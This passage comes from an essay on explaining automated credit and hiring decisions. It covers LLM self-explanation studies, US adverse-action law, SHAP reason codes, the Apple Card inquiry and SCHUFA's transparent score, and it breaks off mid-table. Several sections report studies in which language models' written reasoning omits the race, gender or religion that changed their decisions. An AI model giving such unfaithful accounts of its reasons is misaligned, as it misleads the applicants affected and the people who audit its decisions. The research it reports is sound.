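A more direct test is to change the fact that the model gave as its reason and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small open models choosing between possible answers to quiz questions. When a model gave a missing date of death as its reason for rejecting an answer, for example, he added a sentence with a date to that answer's profile. In one set of three models, this moved the choice more than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. There was no clear effect in a second set of three models, or in the first set when it had six options instead of four. With six options, even the irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when he added it to the rejected profile than to one the model hadn't mentioned. So a stated reason sometimes affects the choice, but a different choice after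 the edit doesn't prove that it did.

Companies can also ask a model which change would have altered its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often propose changes that do alter their decisions. However, one style of prompt produced smaller changes that looked more sensible to people but altered the decision less often. A company that picks the prompt with the most convincing results could therefore end up with less accurate explanations.

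### What models left out in hiring and lending

Researchers have run similar tests on decisions about people instead of quiz questions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job applicants, changing only the signs of race and gender on their résumés. With simple instructions and a warning not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, the models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

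In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases, so someone who read it would have had no reason to suspect that either had affected the decision.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such hidden influences. A language model proposes features that might matter and writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. The researchers then compare the decisions. They count an influence as hidden if it shifts decisions significantly but the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The hidden influences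 on loans were these:

| Difference between the two loan applications | Models affected | Rise in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male applicant | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Better English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| More formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Minority instead of majority ethnicity | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority instead of majority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |

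The model affected by religion was Claude Sonnet 4. In one pair of applications with identical finances, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision. The reasoning for the refusal described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the reasoning for the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Religion appeared as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

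The method has weaknesses. Changing one feature in a text can change others, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed features for reasons like this. A model can also have a low rate of hidden influences because it is more open about what influences it, not because it is fairer. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often mentioned applicants' likely ethnicity in its reasoning, so many influences on its decisions didn't count as hidden.

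The gaps don't always favour women, either. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with different genders and ethnic groups but the same work history, education and skills. Five older models estimated salaries that were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average for the male versions. Part of the gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where names, titles and pronouns had a measurable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The task, the wording and the models differed from those in the interview experiments, so a company can't predict from published results which group its own system will favour.

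Telling a model to ignore gender may not help. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when scoring Japanese résumés, even when instructed to disregard name and gender. Removing the name nearly eliminated the effect. But other details can also reveal personal characteristics. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps when they removed the names and added only a college affiliation. They reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by editing the models' internal representations of race and gender. A company can do this only if it has access to the model's weights.

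#### Models that give no reasons

A company can also use a language model that writes no reasons. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) examines "typed decision models", which read a text and return only a probability for each permitted answer. Because these models are fast and their output is numeric, a company can apply LIME or SHAP directly to the words of the text.

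That removes the risk of a plausible but misleading explanation, but it brings back the problems of attribution. For example, if two phrases each justify a refusal, deleting one may lower the probability of refusal only from 0.989 to 0.943, so both look unimportant. Delaunay found that SHAP handled such cases better on a scale that stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1, but that this scale gave worse results when two phrases mattered only in combination. Some of the models also changed their answers when he asked two questions in one request. A lender that asked about default and fraud together might therefore refuse someone it would otherwise have approved.

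### Whether matching human explanations is enough

People don't reliably report their own reasons either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by lawyers at Debevoise, argues on similar grounds that generative AI need only meet the standard we apply to people. A loan officer may not know how much her view of the economy influenced a refusal, and the lawyers on a hiring committee may disagree about why they chose a candidate. US credit law requires only the main reasons, not the exact weight of every factor. The paper suggests that if a résumé-scoring tool can name the two factors that weighed most heavily, that is no different from what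 we could expect of a person.

The comparison would be fair if the tool named the right two factors, but Debevoise also concedes that a language model's account of its own output "almost certainly won't be accurate". A company that wants to know the main reasons therefore has to test the model rather than just ask it.

Testing is much easier with a model than with a person. A loan officer who received Ana's file again under another name would probably remember it, so researchers who study human bias send matched applications to many employers instead. In one such experiment, cited by Keita and colleagues, distinctively Black names reduced the rate of replies by 2.1 percentage points across more than 83,000 applications. This is strong evidence about employers as a group, but it can't show whether a particular applicant lost an interview because of her name. A company can run a model on Ana's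 file under her name and another as often as it likes. It should repeat both versions, because language models can answer the same request differently, and use its real instructions, because the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found depended on the instructions.

A model can also do more damage than one biased officer. If a lender used Claude Sonnet 4 for 100,000 applications like those in the experiment, a gap of 3.7 points would amount to 3,700 approvals. Loan officers have different prejudices, so an applicant whom one of them treats unfairly may do better with another. If every branch uses the same model, trying another branch won't help, and if several lenders buy it, trying another lender may not help either. A company can find such a pattern with the outcome tests described earlier, though not by reading the model's explanations one at a time, and can then correct it everywhere at once.

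Language models' explanations should therefore meet a higher standard than people's, because companies can easily run a check on a model that they can't run on their staff. Before Ana's lender sends her a reason that a language model wrote, it could edit her file to change the fact that the reason cites, then run the decision again several times. If she is still refused, the stated reason may have made no difference, or another reason may be enough to refuse her by itself. The lender should find out which before Ana spends a year acting on the letter.

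## Reason codes in lending

In the United States, Ana's lender would have had to give her reasons long before anyone used SHAP. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and amended it in 1976 to require them to give specific reasons for "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account, making its terms worse or declining to raise a credit limit. Lenders usually comply with reason codes, short standard phrases such as "length of employment" that explain why a person's score was low.

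Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers for most lenders, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender refusing an applicant can either state its reasons or tell her that she may ask for them within 60 days. In the second case, the lender must answer within 30 days of her request, and need not give reasons unless she asks. The CFPB's *Sample Form C-5* (2022) is a template for a letter that offers the reasons on request.

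The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) draws on court rulings and a Senate report to list the purposes of the duty to explain a refusal. Lenders who know they must give reasons should be less inclined to discriminate. Applicants should learn how to improve their credit and be able to correct wrong or incomplete information the lender relied on. Congress also hoped that the notices would increase competition. A notice can serve all these purposes without proving that the refusal was correct.

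The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rule, says that a reason must accurately describe a factor the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see what the factor, such as "age of automobile", has to do with repaying a loan. A lender can't simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach the passing score. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name it. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

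A lender doesn't have to tell an applicant how or why a factor counted against her. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that hers was too short.

### Two lists in one letter

Many refused applicants also receive a second list, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). A lender that used a credit score from an outside agency must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit. These factors explain the agency's score, not the lender's decision. Suppose high card balances lowered an applicant's score, but the lender refused her because her income was too low for the loan. Her letter should list the balances as a key factor in her score and her income as the reason for the refusal. Under the CFPB's interpretation, a lender that lists only the key factors hasn't given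 its reasons for the refusal.

If the lender relied on a credit report, the FCRA also lets her get a free copy from the agency within 60 days and dispute any errors in it. This is more useful for contesting a refusal than either list. With the report, she can trace a vague reason such as "delinquent credit obligations" to a particular payment that was wrongly recorded as missed. She can't use it to find mistakes in the lender's own records or calculations.

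### Twenty-three reasons and a blank line

The main sample letter in Regulation B has a checklist of 23 reasons and a line for any other, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Ana's lender could tick "temporary or irregular employment" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* states that proper use of the form satisfies the duty to give reasons, so lenders have a strong incentive to stay close to its wording.

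That is a problem for a lender whose model uses hundreds of features, few of which match a box. The CFPB addressed it in two circulars, which are policy statements for the authorities that enforce consumer finance law.

In the 2022 circular, the bureau said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender can't defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own model. A footnote added that post-hoc methods such as SHAP only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the methods' accuracy, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". The European laws and Colorado's August draft don't include this check, though the bureau didn't say how to carry it out.

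According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender may not choose the closest reason on the checklist if it doesn't accurately and specifically describe the actual reason for the decision. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, citing "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender considered the profession a sign of future income.

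### What still stands

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, and the bureau lists them in *Withdrawn Guidance*. The text of the 2022 circular is still online, so it's easy to mistake for current policy.

The bureau gave three general reasons in its notice (Federal Register, 2025): it wanted to issue guidance only when necessary and only if this made compliance easier, it was reducing enforcement and so needed less guidance, and it thought nobody could fairly claim to depend on documents that weren't binding. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". It criticised an unrelated opinion about bank fees in a footnote but did not specifically object to what the two circulars said about complex models.

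Most of what was in the withdrawn documents is also in texts the bureau left in place. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and its official interpretation still requires accurate ones. Under the commentary on the sample forms, a lender can't just tick the closest box if it used a different factor. The explicit warning to lenders that complexity is no excuse is gone, and the footnote about validation has no equivalent in the regulation. The bigger change is probably in enforcement. A refused applicant can still sue under ECOA, but she would need to suspect that the reasons in her letter were false.

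The CFPB has since amended other parts of Regulation B. On 22 April 2026 it issued a rule under which ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact (practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group). The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes it. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the bureau adopted the changes largely as proposed in November 2025. Under a second rule, dated 1 May, lenders reporting data on small-business lending no longer have to include their reasons for refusals. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, which summarises both rules, mentions no change to the duty to notify applicants.

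A comparison of groups may show that a stated reason such as "employment gap" excludes far more women than men. Under its April rule, the federal bureau responsible for ECOA now interprets the Act as prohibiting this only if the lender intends it. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in court. SolasAI, a company that sells software for testing models for discrimination, is also a plaintiff.

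### From lost points to reasons

Reason codes suit points tables because a lender can see how many points each item earned. The CFPB's interpretation describes two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can list the items on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who reached or barely exceeded the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

Suppose Ana applies to another lender, which uses a true points table with four items and requires 100 points. She gets 70. The numbers in brackets show how far she falls short of each comparison:

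| Item | Ana | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 10 | 22 (12) | 38 (28) | 50 (40) |
| Debt | 15 | 32 (17) | 28 (13) | 40 (25) |
| Time at address | 5 | 12 (7) | 14 (9) | 20 (15) |
| Missed payments | 40 | 36 (−4) | 38 (−2) | 45 (5) |
| Total | 70 | 102 (32) | 118 (48) | 155 (85) |

Ana's main problem is her debt if she is compared with people who barely passed, and her job if she is compared with all applicants. The CFPB accepts both methods, so the lender may list either reason first. But full marks for her job would raise her total to 110 and get her the loan, while full marks for debt would raise it only to 95. In her first lender's table, the comparison with people who barely passed identified the change that would have helped, but here it identifies debt, which wouldn't get her the loan.

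If the lender compared her with the best possible applicant, it could give missed payments as a fourth reason, although her record is better than average. It would then have to argue that its results were "substantially similar" to those of one of the two methods described, as the CFPB requires of alternative methods.

### SHAP in place of points

A lender with a tree ensemble can't look up the points for each item, so it computes SHAP values, sorts them and turns the largest negative ones into phrases. A good argument for this is that SHAP reproduces the CFPB's methods for points tables, the case the bureau wrote them for. Each item in a points table contributes separately, so Ana's shortfalls equal her SHAP values with the sign reversed, as long as the software uses the same comparison group and fills in features independently.

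It's less clear what happens when a model's features interact, because there is then no average score for "job" to compare Ana's with. The approved methods give no result for such a model, so nobody can check whether a lender's SHAP values are "substantially similar" to what those methods would have given.

The lender must also choose a reference point, and each of the choices that follow can change the letter too.

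Credit files often contain several features that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose an applicant loses 12 points for a recent missed payment and 10 for a short time at her address. She also loses 9 for her card balance, 8 for the share of her limit in use and 7 for the number of cards near their limit. If the lender ranks each feature separately, the missed payment comes first. But the lender could reasonably add up the three card features, which would put card use first with 24 points. Without grouping, the same problem can take up two or three places on a short list of reasons.

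The lender then has to translate features into phrases, using a table that assigns each feature or group of features to a reason code. An error in the table affects every letter that uses the code. The phrase also has to fit the direction of the effect. For the applicant in Cheon and colleagues' study who could get her loan only by earning less, "income" would have been a true reason, but almost anyone would have taken it to mean that she earned too little. The standard phrase "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would have been false.

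Finally, the lender decides how many reasons to give. Regulation B doesn't set a number, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help, and a lender may not leave out a principal reason. When several shares are nearly equal, the random variation that Hwang and colleagues measured between SHAP runs can determine which reason is left off the list.

An applicant can't see any of these choices in the letter. Requiring lenders to record them and keep them fixed would help a regulator, because lenders couldn't then pick the most convenient version after an applicant complained.

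### Tests of commercial tools

Lenders can buy software that does all this. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and the Stanford economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested such products in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They built models to predict credit card default, from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks, then compared tools from seven companies, including Zest AI and SolasAI, with open-source methods. They published first results in April 2022 and a fuller version in 2023.

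The researchers changed the features each tool named and checked how the model's prediction responded, to see whether those features mattered. Some tools reliably found features that did, even for complex models. But no tool was best at everything, and different tools often named different features for the same applicant. The researchers concluded that lenders need to choose carefully which tools they use and how they use them.

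This is more favorable to lenders than the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, but in those experiments SHAP had to predict the effect of a small change. A reason code only has to identify one of the features that lowered the score.

Reasons can be faithful to the model without being useful as advice. When Cheon and colleagues later ran tests on public credit data, many lists of top SHAP features contained none that could have won approval if changed alone. A lender can therefore buy a tool that passes a faithfulness test and still send letters that mislead most readers.

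### The Apple Card

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Customer service staff couldn't tell them why. Other couples, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and his wife, reported similar differences, and many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women.

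The New York Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no unlawful discrimination. For the individual complaints the department examined, the bank could point to differences in factors such as credit history, income and debt. Many complainants had assumed that a couple who shared their finances would get the same limit, but a lender can assess each partner separately, and someone who only uses a partner's card may have a much thinner credit record.

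The department nonetheless criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency, which Apple and the bank had begun to improve. The bank had reasons for its decisions all along, and a short letter explaining them might have prevented much of the outcry. But US law probably didn't require one. Under Regulation B, offering a customer less credit than she wanted isn't adverse action if she accepts the offer, so a customer who starts using a card with a low limit has no right to the reasons.

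Hansson's wife could have learned from a letter that her credit history was shorter than her husband's, if that was the reason, but not whether women in general got lower limits than similar men. The department could answer that question only because it had the power to demand the bank's data on everybody.

### What a true reason is good for

Lenders have a strong practical case for reason codes. Software can select them in a fraction of a second for millions of applicants, without anyone writing a letter. Applicants need no technical knowledge to read "limited credit experience", and compliance officers can count how often each phrase appears. The sample form gives lenders legal certainty, while a longer account of the model would cost more and might help people game it. Lawyers who advise lenders also doubt that the withdrawn guidance mattered much. In a discussion published by the law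 firm Troutman, Lori Sommerfield said that another opinion withdrawn the same day, on notices to existing customers, was "not all that pivotal".

Consumer groups see a growing gap between lenders' duty to explain refusals and the explanations their models allow. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that one of them, Better Markets, criticised new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Better Markets says the guidance ignores the risk to fair lending when algorithms refuse people without clear reasons.

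Clearer reasons would help, but even a clear and true reason may give an applicant no way to change or dispute the decision. For example, a lender can comply with Regulation B by telling an applicant that it refused her because of the age of her car. She may not be able to afford a newer one, and a newer one may not be enough to get her approved. She can't dispute the reason either, because the car is old and the lender doesn't have to show her that people with old cars default more often.

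Reason codes work best for the third purpose, correcting mistakes. "Temporary or irregular employment" would alert Ana to a mistake if she had held the same job for two years. But "length of employment" might not, since she could assume the lender wants more than two years. If the lender wrote "length of employment: our records show none", she would see the mistake at once. The law allows lenders to write this, the lender already has the data, and the added detail would reveal almost nothing about the model.

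Lenders in Colorado may soon have to disclose more. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that the new law requires banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account. If Ana could see that data, she wouldn't have to guess from a phrase which entry was wrong. The state's Department of Law has now adopted its AI rules, which also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

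## Scores simple enough for the customer to recompute

Reason codes list the factors that lowered a customer's score but leave out the arithmetic. If the model is simple enough, the company can also give her the arithmetic to check on paper. Some researchers argue that companies should use only such models for important decisions, and then nobody would need SHAP or LIME to explain them. The German credit agency SCHUFA came close to this in March 2026, when it introduced a score that customers can add up themselves.

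### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. Its core runs as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation can't match a complex model everywhere. If it did, it would do the model's job, and the company could use it instead of the model.
2. When the data are a table of meaningful features, interpretable models often predict about as well as complex ones.
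3. Mistakes in high-stakes decisions do serious harm, and people can find them more easily in a model they can follow.
4. Companies and public authorities should therefore use interpretable models for such decisions.

An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong about the model for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in. This is a strong objection to LIME, which only approximates the model, but it doesn't apply to counterfactuals. "With a steady job, you would have scored 60" can be exactly true even of a model with a million weights, because the company can run the model again with that change and report the result. However, this tells Ana about only one altered record, while the lender's published table would let her compute the score for any record.

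Step 2 is an empirical claim. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, based on a questionnaire of more than 100 questions. Her alternative is a single rule that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can follow it and object that it counts being a young man against a defendant.

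Rudin also has a general reason to expect such results, which is that a larger Rashomon set (the set of equally good models) is more likely to contain a simple one. Later work by Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues connects this with noise in the data. When an outcome depends heavily on chance, complex models can learn little that simple ones can't. Loan repayment is such an outcome, since borrowers lose their jobs or fall ill for reasons that no credit file could have revealed.

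The evidence for step 3 is mixed. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who saw a two-feature model and its weights were better at predicting the model's estimates. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing when the estimate for an unusual apartment was badly wrong, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them. The participants were judging other people's apartments, whereas a customer who checks her own score knows facts about herself that the model doesn't include. Step 3 is therefore more plausible for her than for an employee who reviews strangers' files.

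### What simplicity costs

Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested step 2 on 20 public datasets. They compared complex models with generalised additive models, which fit one curve for each feature and add up the results, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain complex models of home-equity loans. Rudin's own team instead submitted an interpretable model, which they reported was about as accurate as the complex ones, and won an award.

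Other studies of credit are less favourable to simple scores. Stefan Lessmann and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit-scoring datasets, and several of the complex ones, including random forests, predicted better than logistic regression, the usual basis for a points table. The differences were mostly small, but even those matter to lenders.

The lender from earlier earns €100 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses €900 on each default. If it approves 10,000 loans with a points table and 6% of the borrowers default, its profit is €400,000. A complex model that picks borrowers slightly better might reduce defaults to 5.7% and raise the profit to €430,000. A researcher could reasonably describe the two models as almost equally accurate, but the lender would earn 7.5% more with the complex one.

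Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022) used data on US mortgages to compare traditional models with machine learning. Machine learning predicted default somewhat better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch.

A more serious limit of the favourable studies is that they mostly use data somebody has already summarised. If a dataset describes each borrower with 20 or 30 well-chosen features, a points table can use nearly everything in it. Affirm's model processes credit events in order, and a points table could use that information only if somebody turned it into features first. Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to data with meaningful features, so it may not extend to lenders like Affirm.

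She also concedes that interpretable models can take more work to build, and she proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would forbid a complex model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require a company that wants to use a complex model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The milder rule seems clearly worth having, because it would cost a lender little and would let a regulator see whether the lender is giving up a readable model for a large gain in accuracy or a tiny one.

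### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. Until recently, it told them little about how it scored them. In examples from Blasek (2025), a person received a general score, such as 99.62%, and for a fee, separate scores for different industries, such as 9955 for banks and 9988 for mail-order companies. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, for instance as "logistic regression".

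The old scores may have been fairly simple in form, since logistic regression is based on a weighted sum, and customers couldn't follow them mainly because SCHUFA kept the weights secret. The scores also used many criteria. Blasek says there were more than 250, while Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, says around 100. Blasek's figure is probably better, because it comes from a lecture on scoring, whereas Hesse mentions the number in passing. The two may also be counting different things, since SCHUFA ran several scores at once.

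The new score runs from 100 to 999 points and has twelve criteria. Each earns a number of points, and the score is their sum. The criteria cover:

- how long the customer has had her oldest bank contract, her oldest credit card and her current address
- her activity in the past twelve months, namely new instalment loans, enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, and enquiries from outside banking
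- her existing credit, including the longest remaining term of her instalment loans, her newest credit line, the status of her loans and any mortgage or guarantee
- missed payments on record, and whether her identity has passed a check

Income and savings don't count.

SCHUFA says it made the change partly because its previous scores dated from 2016, and people have since taken out more very small loans and used comparison sites more. It also wanted customers to be able to calculate the score themselves from their own data, "without any statistical expertise". They can do this with an explanation tool in a free online account, which also shows the data SCHUFA holds about them. SCHUFA describes the result as the world's first completely transparent credit score.

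For the score itself, that is a large improvement on a reason code. The points for each criterion in SCHUFA's sum don't depend on the other criteria, whereas in Ana's table the value of a steady job depended on her debt. A customer who can see SCHUFA's points can therefore work out the effect of any change, or of several at once, without a separate counterfactual explanation. She also doesn't have to trust SCHUFA's account of the score, because she can check it by adding up the points.

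The customer still can't recompute the bank's decision. The bank chooses the threshold, and SCHUFA acknowledges that banks use other data alongside its score. A customer with 695 points doesn't know whether the bank required 650 or 700, or whether it refused her because of her income. She needs an explanation from the bank to find out.

The criteria also leave the customer little she can do to raise her score. She can avoid opening new accounts, but she can only wait for her credit card to get older. Some people told consumer advice centres that they now feel forced to keep an expensive contract because they might lose points by switching. If many people do this, the score may also become less accurate, because the length of a contract will be a weaker sign of how they pay their bills.

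### Worse scores with the same finances

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published in June by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, analyses complaints that its members' advice centres received between March and May. It describes people whose rating dropped from "excellent" or "very good" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient" when the new system started, although neither their finances nor their payment behaviour had changed. One man with more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts received a new score of 695, which he felt damaged him. Another said that the old system had raised his rating one day and the new one had sharply lowered it the next.

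vzbv selected particularly striking cases and warns that they can't show how common such problems are. They also don't show that the new score is worse. Two equally accurate models will rate some people differently, so any change of model produces downgrades, and the old rating may have been the mistaken one. SCHUFA has also told customers that they can't directly compare the old and new values.

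The man with the savings has a better argument. SCHUFA's score leaves out his €300,000, which would surely help him repay a loan. The savings are what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. A bank that looks at his account can consider them, but a mail-order company that sees only the score can't.

Many people complained that they did not understand the score, although its calculation is public. One reason may be that they wanted to know why their rating had fallen. To find out, they would need to compare the new points with the old weights, which SCHUFA never published. Some who asked about their own case received only general information about the method.

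People who tried to correct their data also reported problems. One man disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address. He said that SCHUFA would correct the entry only if he sent a registration certificate, which he would have had to pay for, and that it didn't tell him where the entry came from. Another said he had written to ask for information and a correction and had received no answer a month later.

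Some entries are wrong. According to idw, a German science news service, SCHUFA told researchers that 31% of the individual enquiries it handled in 2023 concerned negative entries, such as unpaid debts, and that 15% of those complaints were justified. The 15% isn't the error rate for all entries, because people usually complain when they suspect a mistake. The German government says it has no information on how many entries are wrong. The new score makes a wrong entry easier to spot, since a customer can see how much each entry lowers her score, but she still has to get SCHUFA to correct it.

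### Scores that customers don't see

In late September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA also sells assessments that aren't part of the new score. According to Hesse's summary of their findings, SCHUFA has offered lenders a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025, and lenders request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also get additional data drawn from a pool of 40 criteria. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) adds that the mortgage score uses different features and weights, and that more special models are due to follow. It also reports that the additional data include the number of a person's loans and the size of their loan and leasing commitments.

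SCHUFA denied breaking its promise, saying it had never announced that it would offer only one score. The new score is to replace six older scores for industries such as banking, telecommunications and retail by the end of 2028. vzbv and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch object that the additional assessments are harder for customers to understand than the new score.

There are good reasons for having more than one score. IT Finanzmagazin, otherwise very critical, points out that a bank would be in trouble if it judged a €500,000 mortgage the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan. And 300 requests a week are fewer than 16,000 a year, a small number for an agency with files on 68 million people.

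SCHUFA's reply may be accurate, but its description of the new score encourages customers to expect more. It says that customers and companies now see the same score, so customers can talk to their bank advisers on an equal footing. Yet someone applying for a mortgage could prepare for that conversation by adding up her twelve criteria, while the adviser looks at a different score that the applicant has never seen. The accuracy debate applies here too. If the twelve criteria predicted mortgage defaults as well as a specialised model does, lenders would have no reason to buy the model, so either the simple score is less accurate for these loans or lenders are paying for something they don't need.

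### The October ruling and the new duty to disclose

SCHUFA chose the new score itself and could change it, but the courts and the legislature decide how much the company must explain. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in four cases about explanations that SCHUFA had given in 2023. According to Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, the claimants had received tables with the scores that SCHUFA had passed on in the previous twelve months, the rating levels, the probabilities that they would meet their obligations, and the types of data used with the associated risk of default. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores from the data.

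The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell the plaintiffs more. The Federal Court of Justice set those judgments aside in part and sent the cases back. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), drawing on the court's announcement, attributes this to a limit in the GDPR: SCHUFA must explain a score only if it was decisive for a decision with serious effects, such as a company's refusal to sign a contract. This condition follows the EU Court's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA.

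The person normally has to prove that her score was decisive, which would be hard because only the company knows why it refused her. The court therefore presumes that the score was decisive if SCHUFA sent it to the company and the company turned her down soon afterwards. Colorado's draft rules contain a similar presumption for a similar reason.

The court also held that, where a person has this right, SCHUFA's letters from 2023 didn't satisfy it. Nicolas's headline presents the ruling as a victory for the data collectors, while *Schufa-Score vor Gericht* presents it as one for consumers. Both are fair, because SCHUFA won the appeal but people whom a company has refused now have a realistic way to get an explanation. The ruling doesn't help people whose scores drop without any company refusing them, as in many of vzbv's cases.

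It also leaves open how detailed the explanation must be, which the court in Dresden now has to decide. The EU Court's judgment on CK's phone contract won't settle this, because it doesn't list the information required, as vzbv points out in a submission in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbyists. SCHUFA's new score could weaken its case in Dresden, because after publishing the points for one score, it can't easily argue that customers wouldn't understand them for another.

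Germany has a new law on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. Parliament passed it on 17 April 2026, according to the government's reply to questions from the Left party (Bundesregierung, *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher*, 2026). The law regulates which categories of data a company may use to calculate a score and what the company must tell people. Since 20 November, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf, *Schufa*, 2026).

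This duty adds little for the new standard score, because a customer who can see all twelve point values can rank them herself. It could matter much more for the older scores that SCHUFA hasn't yet replaced and for special ones such as the mortgage score. In June, vzbv asked whether the law would reliably cover every external credit score. Even where it does, a ranking of the main influences is more like a list of reason codes than a calculation anyone can repeat.

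### Whether the points are deserved

One person in vzbv's report asked SCHUFA to review his score because he disagreed with it. SCHUFA replied that the score was correct and couldn't be changed. If "correct" means that SCHUFA added up the points properly, he could have checked that himself, but it wouldn't have answered his complaint that the points were unfair.

Many of the complaints are of this kind. People asked what their home had to do with their finances, or why they should lose points for moving to a cheaper bank. One objected to the points for an old credit card, which put people who had never needed one at a disadvantage. He could make this objection only because SCHUFA had published the criterion. But he can't tell from the points whether it is justified, and an invented example shows why. Suppose that SCHUFA's records on 2,000 people looked like this:

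| Bank account | Credit card | People | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Old | New or none | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| New | Old | 100 | 4 | 4% |
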